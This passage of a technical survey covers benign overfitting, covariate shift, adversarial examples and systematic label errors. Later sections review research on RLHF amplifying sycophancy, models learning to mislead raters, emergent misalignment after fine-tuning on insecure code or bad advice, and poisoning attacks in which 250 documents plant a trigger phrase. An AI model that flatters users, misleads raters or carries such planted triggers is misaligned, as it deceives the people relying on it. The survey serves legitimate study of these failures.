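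The strongest dissent is Zhu and Kang's *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026). On AIME problems, models trained on noisy answers showed signs of collapse after 400 steps, while models trained on clean data kept improving. Five newer training algorithms did no better than the standard one. Stopping earlier would probably have helped on this test. The errors were not random, though; Gupta and Joshi explain that the wrong reference answers came from the model's own mistakes. A model is seldom rewarded for a randomly chosen wrong answer because it seldom produces one, but it often repeats its own mistakes, and here the checker rewarded them. Similarly, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) argues that overall error rates can explain training under random flips but not under errors that the model can learn to trigger.

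A good score after training on noisy rewards can also reflect what the model knew beforehand. According to Gupta and Joshi, completely random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025. One explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, it could complete 54.6 per cent of them from memory, compared with 3.8 per cent for a Llama model. Other researchers attribute the gains to the training algorithm or to the strength of the model. This open question affects much of the literature, because 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

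## Why harmlessness can disappear when conditions change

Excess risk is an average over inputs from the same source as the training data. A small excess risk is therefore weak evidence that a model will do well on inputs from a different source, and even weaker evidence that it will do well on inputs chosen to make it fail. An interpolator can do badly on both, even when its average error on the original source is close to the best possible.

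### Grainier inputs in the linear example

The linear example had 1,000 training examples, ten strong directions of variance 1 and 100,000 weak directions of variance 0.0001. The interpolator stored the label noise in its coefficients on the weak directions. Those coefficients formed a vector of length about 10σ but added only 0.01σ² to the expected squared test error.

Suppose that after training, the variance of every weak direction rises to 0.01, perhaps because a new camera takes grainier pictures. The true relation between inputs and labels stays the same, and so do the model's coefficients. But the stored noise now costs

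100σ² × 0.01 = σ²

which is the full noise variance. Neither the training error nor a test on the old source would have given any warning. Each weak feature is still small, with a typical size of 0.1 compared with 1 for a strong feature, but the total variance of the weak features has risen from 10 to 1,000.

An explicit ridge penalty λ would have shortened the stored-noise vector to 100σ/(10 + λ). If the signal variance equals the noise variance, the approximate formulas used earlier give these excess risks:

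| Ridge penalty | Old source | New source |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (interpolation) | 0.020σ² | 1.01σ² |
| 20 | 0.012σ² | 0.12σ² |
| 90 | 0.020σ² | 0.03σ² |

The first and last models have the same average error on the old source, so an ordinary test could not distinguish between them. On the new source, the interpolator's excess risk is more than thirty times as high.

### Shifts that hurt and shifts that help

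A change in the inputs that leaves their relation to the labels intact is called covariate shift. Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, proved bounds for interpolators that overfit benignly on the original source. If the shift multiplies the variances of the k strong directions by α and those of the weak ones by β, the noise cost becomes, up to constants,

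σ² · (α·k/n + β·n/Rₖ)

With α = 1 and β = 100, this gives the 1.01σ² in the table. A shift that lowers both variances reduces the noise cost. If one rises and the other falls, the result depends on how many weak directions there are. Suppose the strong variances double and the weak ones fall to a tenth:

| Weak directions | Noise cost before | Noise cost after |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.11σ² | 0.03σ² |
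| 100,000 | 0.020σ² | 0.021σ² |
| 1,000,000 | 0.011σ² | 0.020σ² |

With 10,000 weak directions, most of the error comes from stored noise, and the shift reduces that noise's effect on predictions. With a million, most of the error comes from estimating the strong coefficients, and the shift magnifies it. Adding weak directions also limits the error caused by a rise in their variance. With ten million of them, the hundredfold increase would add only 0.01σ² to the error.

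The theorem assumes that the old and new inputs vary along the same set of directions. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption in *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models*. They found that the error shrinks at the same rate as without a shift if the strong directions change by a bounded factor and the weak part of the inputs does not become much larger overall. Only the training inputs must still spread their weak variance over many directions.

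They also give an example in which a large shift does lasting damage. The variances in the weak directions are of order 1/√n in training and of order 1 at test time. With a ridge penalty of √n, the excess risk falls as 1/n when the test inputs have no component in those directions, but stays above a constant multiple of the noise variance after the shift. No other penalty makes the error fall faster than 1/√n. The example has only about √n weak directions, so it concerns ridge regression in general and not a perfect fit to noisy data.

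Principal component regression avoids the problem. It finds the directions in which the training inputs vary most and fits a regression using only those, so it stores almost nothing in the weak directions. Tang and colleagues proved that its error still falls as 1/n after the shift, provided the signal lies in the strong directions.

Mallinar and colleagues tested their predictions on a two-class version of CIFAR-10. Blurring the test images reduced their variance and made a linear interpolator more accurate than on the originals. Adding pixel noise increased the variance of the weak directions and made the interpolator less accurate. These results are encouraging because they matched the predictions even though neither change fits the theorem's assumptions exactly.

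Neural networks followed the linear pattern only when the inputs had more dimensions than there were training examples. With fewer dimensions, even shifts that should have reduced the error increased it, however wide the network was. Image networks trained to interpolate CIFAR-10 did worse on both blurred and noisy images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so although these networks have many parameters, their inputs have too few dimensions for the linear theory to be a good guide.

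### Adapting to the new source

A developer who has labelled data from the new source can fine-tune the old model on them. *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Kim, Kim and Park, 2025) analyses a method that fits the new data exactly while changing the old model's coefficients as little as possible. Compared with training on the new data alone, this always adds variance, because the old coefficients contain noise from their own training data. The method can still help if it reduces statistical bias by more than it adds variance.

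Fine-tuning a model that was fitted to old data can work better or worse than fitting the new data alone, depending on the noise. Suppose a linear model has 2,000 features of equal variance, with 1,000 old examples and 200 new ones. The true coefficient vector for the new data has squared length 1 and differs from the old one by a vector of squared length 0.2. With a noise variance of 0.1, the calculated excess risk is 0.91 for an interpolator of the new data alone and 0.64 for the fine-tuned one. With a noise variance of 1, the figures are 1.01 and 1.55, so starting from the old model increases the risk.

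In the linear example, an interpolator retrained from scratch on inputs with the higher weak variance would have an error of only 0.01σ² from stored noise, but it would lose about a quarter of the signal variance, as calculated earlier. Benign overfitting can also be lost when training and test inputs change together. Imanov, Turhan and Jafarli (2026), in *A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting*, construct a change in the covariance matrix that becomes negligible relative to the whole matrix as n grows, yet raises the limiting error from stored noise from zero to about 0.17σ². The weak variances are so small that even such a slight change can multiply them many times over. Adding even enormous variance has little effect on this error if the number of directions it is added to is small compared with n. Their theorems concern a standard approximation to the risk, and their simulations support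 that approximation.

### When separating the data rules out robustness

In the cases so far, label noise caused the damage. *Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022) proves that fitting every training example can be harmful even when every label is correct.

Their setting has a core feature, which always relates to the label in the same way, and a spurious feature, whose relation to the label varies from place to place. In X-ray diagnosis, the core feature could be a sign of disease, and the spurious one a trace of the scanner that happens to accompany disease in one hospital. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is

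x = y·μ_c + θ·y·μ_s + noise

The core feature μ_c and the spurious feature μ_s are perpendicular vectors. The noise is Gaussian, with variance σ² in each of d directions. The parameter θ sets how the spurious feature relates to the label. At θ = 1 the spurious feature indicates the same label as the core feature, at θ = 0 it is uninformative, and at θ = −1 it indicates the opposite label.

The learner gets data from two training environments, such as two hospitals, and knows which example came from which. The first has θ = 1 and the second a different value, such as 0. Wald and colleagues judge a linear classifier w by its robust error, the highest error rate for any θ between −1 and 1. For a given θ, the error rate is

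Q((w·μ_c + θ·w·μ_s) / (σ‖w‖))

where Q(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds t. If w·μ_s is at least as large as w·μ_c, the numerator is zero or negative at θ = −1, and the classifier is wrong at least half the time.

The theorem requires more than 65 examples from each environment, N in total. For any target error above zero, it states that there are feature strengths, a noise level and a dimension for which all of the following hold, each with probability at least 99 per cent:

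- A two-stage method finds a classifier with a robust error below the target.
- Some classifiers separate the training data with a clear margin, and simple averaging finds one.
- Any classifier that a learner derives from the data, and that separates them with the required margin, has a robust error of at least one half.

The last statement covers every learning rule, including rules designed to ignore spurious features. It treats the directions of μ_c and μ_s as random, so the learner cannot know them in advance.

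#### The two-stage method

The method splits each environment's data in half. It uses one half to compute a classifier for each environment, by multiplying each input by its label and averaging the results. It uses the other half to choose only two numbers, the weights for combining the two classifiers. The combined classifier must give positive examples the same average score in both environments.

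Suppose θ is 1 in the first environment and 1/2 in the second. Apart from noise, the two classifiers are μ_c + μ_s and μ_c + μ_s/2. Subtracting half the first from the second leaves μ_c/2, which contains no spurious feature.

This classifier gives a negative weight to every training example in the first environment's average. In high dimensions, an example's score depends mostly on its own weight, as it did when the minimum-norm interpolator stored noise. In the theorem's setting, the classifier therefore gets those training examples wrong, although it is almost always right on new ones.

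#### Why a margin forces the use of the spurious feature

The theorem requires every training example to lie on the correct side of the boundary by more than γ times the typical length of an input, where γ can be any positive number up to 1/(4√N). Without this condition the theorem would fail, because one could take a robust classifier and add an exception for each training example it gets wrong. The spiked line from the spring example works this way.

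The dimension matters because a learner with no prior information about where μ_c and μ_s lie has almost no chance of finding them outside the span of its training inputs. Its classifier is in effect a weighted sum of those inputs, each multiplied by its label. Because different inputs are nearly perpendicular and both features are weak compared with the total length of an input, each example needs its own positive weight to reach the margin. If the weight vector has length 1, each weight must be at least about γ.

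Let the environments have N₁ and N₂ examples, with θ = 1 and θ = 0. The weights on the first environment then add up to at least N₁γ, while those on the second add up to at most √N₂. The first environment's share of the total weight is at least

N₁γ / (N₁γ + √N₂)

All of that weight carries the spurious feature. With 800 and 100 examples and a margin of 1/120, the share is at least 40 per cent. If the squared length of μ_s is more than 2.5 times that of μ_c, then w·μ_s exceeds w·μ_c and the robust error is at least one half. This argument leaves out the proof's constants but shows why no choice of weights helps.

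The vector μ_c is a robust interpolator that separates the training data with a margin. But the data do not contain enough information to distinguish it from the many other classifiers that separate them equally well.

#### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem proves that bad cases exist under restrictive conditions. The dimension must grow at least as fast as N², where N is the number of training examples, so 900 examples would require about 810,000 dimensions, ignoring constant factors. The spurious feature may also have to be considerably stronger than the core one.

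The theorem also requires that the second environment not contradict the first too clearly. With 800 examples from the first environment, 100 from the second, and a margin of 1/120, the second environment's θ must be above about −0.04. For the theorem to cover every θ down to −1, the first environment would need about 4,600 times as many examples as the second. The error of one half applies to the worst θ, and the same classifier can be accurate in hospitals that resemble the first one.

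In simulations with 800 and 100 examples, Wald and colleagues tried five published methods for suppressing spurious features. All five improved worst-case accuracy when the dimension was low. As the dimension grew, the methods began to fit every training example, and their advantage over ordinary training faded. The two-stage method never fit every training example, and it learned robust classifiers as the dimension grew.

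The next experiment used Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. A linear classifier was trained to recognise the birds from random features computed by a pretrained image network, with a penalty for differences in the rate of missed positives between the two backgrounds. The penalty narrowed this gap when there were few features, but it stopped working from about 1,000 features, where the classifier began to fit all its training data. In the two-stage method, the same penalty narrowed the gap by 20 per cent on average, regardless of the number of features.

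This supports the practical warning more than the theorem. The test compared error rates on two known backgrounds, not the worst case, and both stages used the whole training set. The penalty may also have failed for a simpler reason. A classifier that gets every training example right misses no positives in the training data on either background, so a penalty computed on that data has little to correct.

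### Inputs that an attacker picks

In the linear example, the harm depends heavily on whether the new direction of variation is independent of the trained model. If all the weak variance at test time, 10 in total, lies along a single weak direction fixed before training, the stored noise still adds only 0.01σ² to the test error on average. If that variance lies along the stored-noise vector, the noise adds 1,000σ². A natural shift is unlikely to line up with that vector, but an attacker who knows the model can compute it.

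An adversarial example is an input with a small change designed to cause an error. In a linear model, a change of length a can move the prediction by up to a times the length of the coefficient vector. A typical input in the example has length about 4.5. Changing it by 0.1 along the stored-noise vector moves the prediction by σ, while a change of the same size in a random direction moves it by about 0.003σ.

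Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, proved that as the data grow, a benign minimum-norm interpolator's ordinary excess risk goes to zero while its error under attacks of any fixed size goes to infinity. This can happen even if the true function is perfectly robust. The model keeps its signal only if the total variance in the weak directions is small compared with n, but the same condition makes the stored-noise vector long.

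The effect vanishes without label noise, because the interpolator's coefficient vector is then never longer than the true one. Hao and Zhang also proved that in some problems no ridge penalty keeps both kinds of error small. The result requires that neither the variances nor the true coefficients fall off too quickly. But in the linear example all the signal lies in ten strong directions, so a ridge penalty of 90 shortens the stored-noise vector from 10σ to σ without changing the ordinary excess risk.

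#### Wrong labels as weak spots

Classifiers have a similar weakness, whether or not they are linear. If a classifier has memorised a wrong label, a small change to any correctly classified input nearby can cause an error. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) proves this for data that fall into small clusters, each containing a single class. With 100 equally likely clusters and 10 per cent wrong labels, about 9,200 training examples are enough to put a wrong label in every cluster with 99 per cent probability. An attacker who can move an input across its cluster can then fool any classifier that fits the data perfectly, even one that is wrong only at the mislabelled points and has no test error on unaltered inputs.

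Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, removed the assumption about clusters. For any distribution on a bounded region, an attacker can fool every interpolator of noisy labels on at least a quarter of inputs once the sample is large enough. The required sample size can grow exponentially with the dimension. For MNIST digits, a rough calculation gives more than 10⁷⁸⁴ images, yet networks trained on 50,000 already show the effect.

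No proof can close this gap without further assumptions. Paleka and Sanyal showed that, for inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, a robust interpolator exists for up to 1.01^d examples, which is about 19 trillion at the dimension of a CIFAR-10 image. They conclude that the vulnerability of real networks must depend on their inductive bias. If a network cannot confine a wrong label to a tiny region, a larger neighbourhood around that example becomes unsafe.

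Experiments by Sanyal and colleagues show how average and worst-case error can differ. They made a simple data set by adding random pixel noise to one image of a 0 and one of a 1, then flipped some of the labels. With enough pixel noise, a network fitted all the labels, including the flipped ones. Over a range of flip rates, its test error stayed close to zero while its error under attack jumped. Far fewer attacks succeeded early in training, when the network had learned the clean examples but not the flipped ones. An ordinary test would have shown little benefit from stopping then.

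Label noise is only one cause of this vulnerability. Sanyal and colleagues found that removing wrong labels does not make networks robust, and attributed part of the remaining weakness to decision boundaries that are too simple.

#### Adversarial training

The usual defence, adversarial training, fits the model to the most damaging version of each training example, which also discourages memorisation. Sanyal and colleagues gave 15 per cent of the MNIST images random labels. An ordinary network fitted every label, while an adversarially trained one failed to fit 997, 994 of them randomised. But if they used the standard 60,000 training images, about 9,000 had random labels, so the adversarially trained network still memorised most of them.

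Making a model more robust can lower its accuracy on ordinary data, because a model that memorises fewer errors also tends to miss rare but correct examples. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training against fairly strong attacks lowered accuracy on ordinary test images from 95.25 to 81.62 per cent.

Some models can still be robust when they fit their data perfectly under adversarial training. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* (Chen, Cao and Gu, 2021) proves this for linear classifiers with noisy labels and moderate attacks. This is consistent with Hao and Zhang's result, which is about regression trained without attacks.

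In April 2026, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, extended the idea to a simplified vision transformer, a network that treats an image as a sequence of patches. In their model, one patch contains a signal μ that identifies the class and the others contain random noise. The attacker can change each patch by at most τ. Let S be the length of μ divided by the typical length of a noise patch. If the number of examples times S² is large enough and τ is moderate, adversarial training brings the training loss under attack close to zero, and the test errors are at most

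clean error ≤ exp(−C·d·S²)

error under attack ≤ exp(−C·d·S²·(1 − τ/‖μ‖)²)

where d is the dimension of a patch and C is a constant. If C·d·S² is 20, the bound on clean error is about two in a billion. Under attacks half as long as the signal, the bound is 0.7 per cent, and at 80 per cent of the signal's length it is 45 per cent, which is almost no guarantee.

When attacks are small, the network trains much as it would on clean images. With larger attacks, the attention mechanism barely learns and keeps weighting all patches about equally, so the network acts like a linear model and needs a stronger signal or more data. Still larger attacks cause substantial errors.

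Zhang and colleagues report that experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet agree with their conditions. However, their theorem requires d to grow at least as the fourth power of the number of examples, which no real image set comes close to satisfying. It also assumes that every training label is correct and that the noise is in the patches. The result shows that a transformer can fit irrelevant detail without becoming fragile, but it does not cover memorising wrong labels.

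### Sensitivity to one training example

A single training example can also strongly influence a model's behaviour at some inputs without affecting its average error. Suppose one label in the linear example changes by 1 and the model is trained again. The prediction at a typical new input moves by only about 0.004, but the prediction at the input whose label changed moves by 1, because the model fits that label exactly.

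*A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (Katende, 2026) examines this kind of sensitivity by bounding how far apart the predictions of two training runs that differ in one example can drift at any input. If the bound is small, the expected gap between training error and risk is also small. A second theorem states that some interpolators have small excess risk even though no such bound can be small for them.

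Katende only sketches the proof of the second theorem, using benign linear regression, but the first theorem leads to a similar conclusion more directly. When a model interpolates noisy labels, its risk exceeds its training error by at least σ², so the sensitivity bound must be at least σ² on average, however close the model comes to the best possible predictor.

Average error barely reflects this sensitivity because a fresh input is almost never very close to any particular training example. But in use, the same cases often come back. A diagnostic model that has memorised one patient's wrong diagnosis can be accurate for nearly all new patients and still repeat the mistake whenever a doctor submits that patient's scan again.

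## Training errors that are systematic rather than random

A model that has memorised one misread scan can still be accurate for nearly all new patients. But if every doctor at a hospital misreads the same kind of shadow, a model can learn the mistake and repeat it on new patients. The theorems on benign overfitting don't cover such systematic errors, because they assume that label errors average to zero at every input.

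### Why more data does not remove the error

Let f(x) be the correct answer for input x, and suppose the labels are

y = f(x) + b(x) + ε

Here b(x) is the average error of the labels at x, and ε is the random remainder, which averages to zero at every input and has variance σ². The error b belongs to the labels, so it is different from both inductive bias and statistical bias. For any predictor h,

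E[(y − h(x))²] = E[(h(x) − f(x) − b(x))²] + σ²

because the cross term with ε vanishes. The best predictor of these labels is therefore f + b, not f. A learner whose excess risk tends to zero converges to f + b, and its squared error against the correct answers tends to E[b(x)²], however much data it receives. This is true of a benign interpolator and of a well-regularised model alike, so the perfect fit is not the cause.

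In the spring example, b could come from a ruler with its first centimetre missing. Every reading is then 1 cm too high, and a million readings give an accurate estimate of a line that is 1 cm too high. Checking the line with the same ruler would not reveal the error, because the new readings would also be 1 cm too high.

Systematic errors do more damage when they follow patterns that a model learns easily. In the linear example with ten strong and 100,000 weak directions, suppose that the systematic error b is half of one strong input, so its variance is 0.25. The minimum-norm interpolator recovers 99 per cent of b, as it does of the signal, and its squared error against the truth rises by about 0.245. If b had the same variance but depended on a single weak input, the interpolator would learn only about 1 per cent of it and fit the rest as it fits noise, and the squared error would rise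 by about 0.005. An explicit ridge penalty of 90 would lower the share of b learned in the strong direction from 99 to 91 per cent, but it would shrink the signal there by the same factor.

Whether label errors harm a classifier depends on which label is most common at each input. Random flips that affect fewer than half the labels leave the correct label most common at every input. A systematic error can make the wrong label most common for one kind of input, even if few labels are wrong overall.

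### Raters who approve confident wrong answers

Suppose a company pays raters to approve or reject a chatbot's answers and trains a classifier on their verdicts. One answer in ten is about medication. Half of the medication answers are wrong, and half of the wrong ones sound confident, so confident wrong answers about medication make up 2.5 per cent of the total. The raters cannot check these and approve 90 per cent of them. They misjudge 10 per cent of all other answers, at random.

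With enough data, the classifier learns the raters' usual verdict for each kind of answer. It then judges every answer correctly except the confident wrong medication answers, which it always approves. The company tests it on new answers labelled by the same raters. The table compares it with a perfect classifier, using as the test label either one rater's verdict or the majority verdict of three raters who slip independently.

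| Classifier | Errors by one rater's labels | Errors by majority label | True errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the raters | 10% | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| Always right | 12% | 5.2% | 0% |

The test does not reveal the fault, and it ranks the faulty classifier above the perfect one. Extra raters make the ranking more misleading, because majority voting removes most of the random slips but raises the approval rate for confident wrong medication answers from 90 to 97 per cent.

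Filtering can make a systematic error more consistent. A common way to clean data is to discard examples whose labels a trained model assigns low probability. Here that would remove the raters' slips, including the one case in ten where a rater correctly rejected a confident wrong answer about medication. In the remaining data, raters would approve every such answer.

Experts who can verify the answers would find the fault, but they need to check medication answers specifically. About fifty of 200 medication answers would be of the affected kind, compared with only about five of 200 answers picked at random, where a few wrong approvals could look like isolated mistakes.

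### Training against a flawed reward

The error becomes more serious when developers use the learned verdicts as a reward. A well-studied case is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues analyzed existing human preference data and found that raters are more likely to prefer responses that match the user's views.

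Suppose raters choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one in 62 per cent of comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward for agreeing then exceeds the reward for correcting by

ln(0.62/0.38) ≈ 0.49

Collecting more comparisons makes this estimate more precise without making the gap smaller.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what happens next. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to earn a high reward while penalising it for moving away from its starting point. In the ideal case, the new probability of each response is proportional to

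(old probability) × exp(β × reward)

where β measures how strongly training favours the reward over staying close to the original model. If the original model agrees with a false belief 20 per cent of the time, and all agreeing answers earn 0.49 more than all corrections, the rate rises to 29 per cent at β = 1, 64 per cent at β = 4 and 93 per cent at β = 8. A modest preference among raters can therefore become nearly universal behaviour in the model.

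Developers can also use a reward without further training, by drawing several responses and keeping the one that scores highest. In the same example, this returns an agreeing answer 59 per cent of the time with four draws and 97 per cent with sixteen. The size of the reward gap does not affect these figures, because the highest-scoring response is kept however small its lead.

In real reward models, scores vary within each group, so the effect can be weaker or reversed. Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps favouring agreement were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration they tested. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement that is just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its original level.

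Experiments with human raters show the same gap between approval and accuracy. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), training raised human approval by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points in two question-answering setups and by 14.3 points in programming, while correctness barely improved. Raters also confidently accepted more wrong answers from the trained models.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar fault in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released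 it and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, so the ratings may be only part of the cause.

Written rules do not always prevent systematic errors in labels. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a language model compared responses under guidelines that explicitly discourage sycophancy, yet a reward model fitted to its choices gave sycophancy a positive weight. The researchers responded by forbidding positive weights on undesirable behaviours. This adds information that the labels lack, but it works only for faults that someone has already identified.

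These results all concern learning from bad data, and none depends on a reward model that fits every comparison. A single pass through the data is enough to learn a common preference.

### Narrow errors and broad misbehaviour

The f + b calculation predicts that a model will repeat an error on inputs like those in its training data. Language models sometimes misbehave much more widely. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with insecure code and no warning. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

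The rate of misaligned answers depends on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the well-known rate of 20 per cent comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues chose after seeing which produced interesting answers. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6 per cent. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the rate also varies with the model that judges the answers and the threshold for counting an answer as misaligned, and that a low overall rate can hide large changes in particular behaviours.

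Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and extended it to ordinary bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training on either kind of wrong answer caused broad misalignment, slightly more so when the errors were subtle, while training on correct answers did not. Reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers also produced misaligned models. A flawed reward can therefore cause misalignment beyond the specific mistakes it rewards.

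They suggest that a model learns internal features for different kinds of character during pretraining, and that strengthening a malicious one is an easy way for the model to predict bad answers. Artificially activating one such feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models misbehave less.

#### Replications

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it much less reliable in other models. They fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code and on secure code, and scored how their answers to 240 prompts differed. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned in both training runs, and three others did in one run. Fine-tuning on reckless medical advice raised misalignment in all 12 models.

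The researchers also saved each model at regular intervals. In the seven runs where insecure code caused misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93 per cent of the coding task by the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared. In five of the seven, stopping early avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90 per cent of the task performance. Stopping early failed for medical advice, where misalignment appeared after about 39 per cent of the learning. Bad medical advice is close to what the test prompts measure, so a model could hardly learn to give it without also showing misalignment on those prompts.

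Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) had less success in separating the two in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* They tried different learning schedules on one narrow task, and no strong run combined better general behaviour with an equally low training loss.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that misalignment spreads through ordinary generalisation. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far 822 test prompts lay from the training data in the model's internal representation. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm across 12 combinations of model and data. They averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best-performing layer, so the correlation for single prompts is probably weaker. They also rewrote advice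 as code, and code as advice, without changing the content, which cut misalignment by 52.5 per cent on average.

These findings make emergent misalignment fit the f + b account better. The model extends the error to inputs it treats as similar to the training inputs, and that similarity depends partly on surface features such as format. But the account cannot predict how far the error will spread, because the labels give no information about b outside the training inputs.

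The experiments do not show that interpolation causes the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute it to overtraining, but their models made only one pass over 5,400 examples. A model can also learn to write insecure code without reproducing every training answer. Almost every answer in these data sets was bad by design, so the models were not memorising scattered exceptions to a correct rule.

### What clean data and regularisation can do

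Real training sets usually mix good examples with bad ones. If a share s(x) of the labels at input x have an error of size e(x), the average error is

b(x) = s(x) × e(x)

Clean examples of the same kind of input lower s(x). Clean examples of other inputs don't change it, but they may stop the model from extending the error to those inputs.

The amount of bad data that causes visible harm varies widely. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI kept the data set at 6,000 examples and found that misalignment appeared when 25 per cent of the answers were wrong for health advice, and 75 per cent for code. An internal feature linked to misalignment became more active at only 5 per cent. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports that accuracy and safety in GPT-4o fell sharply with 10 per cent incorrect data. None of these percentages is a safe limit for other tasks.

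Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested what happens when the clean data cover different inputs from the faulty data. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20 per cent were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions. When they changed a question about what to do on a boring road trip to one about a boring fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of the answers were misaligned.

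They also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and trained for one pass. The table gives the share of misaligned answers to the same general questions, with and without an instruction to format the answer as a Python string.

| Model and share of insecure code | Ordinary prompt | Prompt resembling code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
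| GPT-4.1, 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Training on the clean conversations taught the models when the bad behaviour did not apply, but did much less to remove it in the cases where it did. A standard test would have missed the remaining bad behaviour.

Later training on clean data has a similar limitation. Wang and colleagues suppressed almost all visible misalignment in one model with about 120 examples of secure code. But Dubiński and colleagues found that even after 10,000 clean conversations, prompts resembling code could still provoke misaligned answers. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at first seemed to repair a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with 40 examples of good financial advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid repair disappeared,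 and bad advice could misalign the repaired model again.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) got better results with regularisation in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad code and on bad legal, medical and security advice. One defence added 5 per cent clean examples, chosen because misaligned models predicted them much worse than an aligned model did. Another penalised the model for changing its predicted probabilities (a KL penalty). The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers for two of the data sets.

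| Training data and defence | General questions | Questions from the training field |
|---|---|---|
| Bad code, none | 4.0 | 51.6 |
| Bad code, selected clean examples | 0.3 | 52.8 |
| Bad code, KL penalty | 0.4 | 25.7 |
| Bad medical advice, none | 19.8 | 51.7 |
| Bad medical advice, selected clean examples | 1.5 | 52.4 |
| Bad medical advice, KL penalty | 1.6 | 35.8 |

Across the four data sets, the selected examples cut misalignment on general questions by about 94 per cent. The model still learned the bad behaviour in the training field just as well. This was one of the researchers' aims, because a customer may want an unusual but legitimate behaviour there. The KL penalty reduced both the misalignment on general questions and the bad behaviour in the training field. It can work where a ridge penalty would not, because it pulls the model towards an earlier version that did not have the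 error. But it stopped the model from learning arithmetic with redefined symbols, where ordinary fine-tuning reached about 30 per cent accuracy. Each score comes from a single run.

Early stopping may also hide misalignment without removing it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that in Schreiber and Goldstein's own follow-up tests, early stopping removed the misalignment in one model but only suppressed its expression in another.

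### A few hundred corrupted documents

An attacker who plants training data can exploit the formula b = s × e. If the planted examples contain a phrase that appears nowhere else, every training example with that phrase is bad. Adding clean text without the phrase lowers the share of bad documents in the whole data set, but not among documents that contain the phrase. Measuring average error on ordinary test inputs won't reveal the problem either, because those inputs don't contain the phrase.

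Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many documents a poisoning attack needs. They pretrained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving most of the larger models proportionally more clean text. In models of every size, 250 corrupted documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a particular phrase and behave normally otherwise. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training tokens. The attack failed with 100 documents.

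Similarly, in fine-tuning, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of corrupted ones needed to plant the behaviour. In a related experiment, further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the planted behaviour, so clean data can help even without examples of the phrase. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the behaviour would survive realistic safety training. More complex behaviours might also need more corrupted documents.

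This is also learning from bad data rather than interpolation. The models applied the planted rule to new text, and they did not need to fit the rest of their training data perfectly to learn it.

### Traits passed on through numbers

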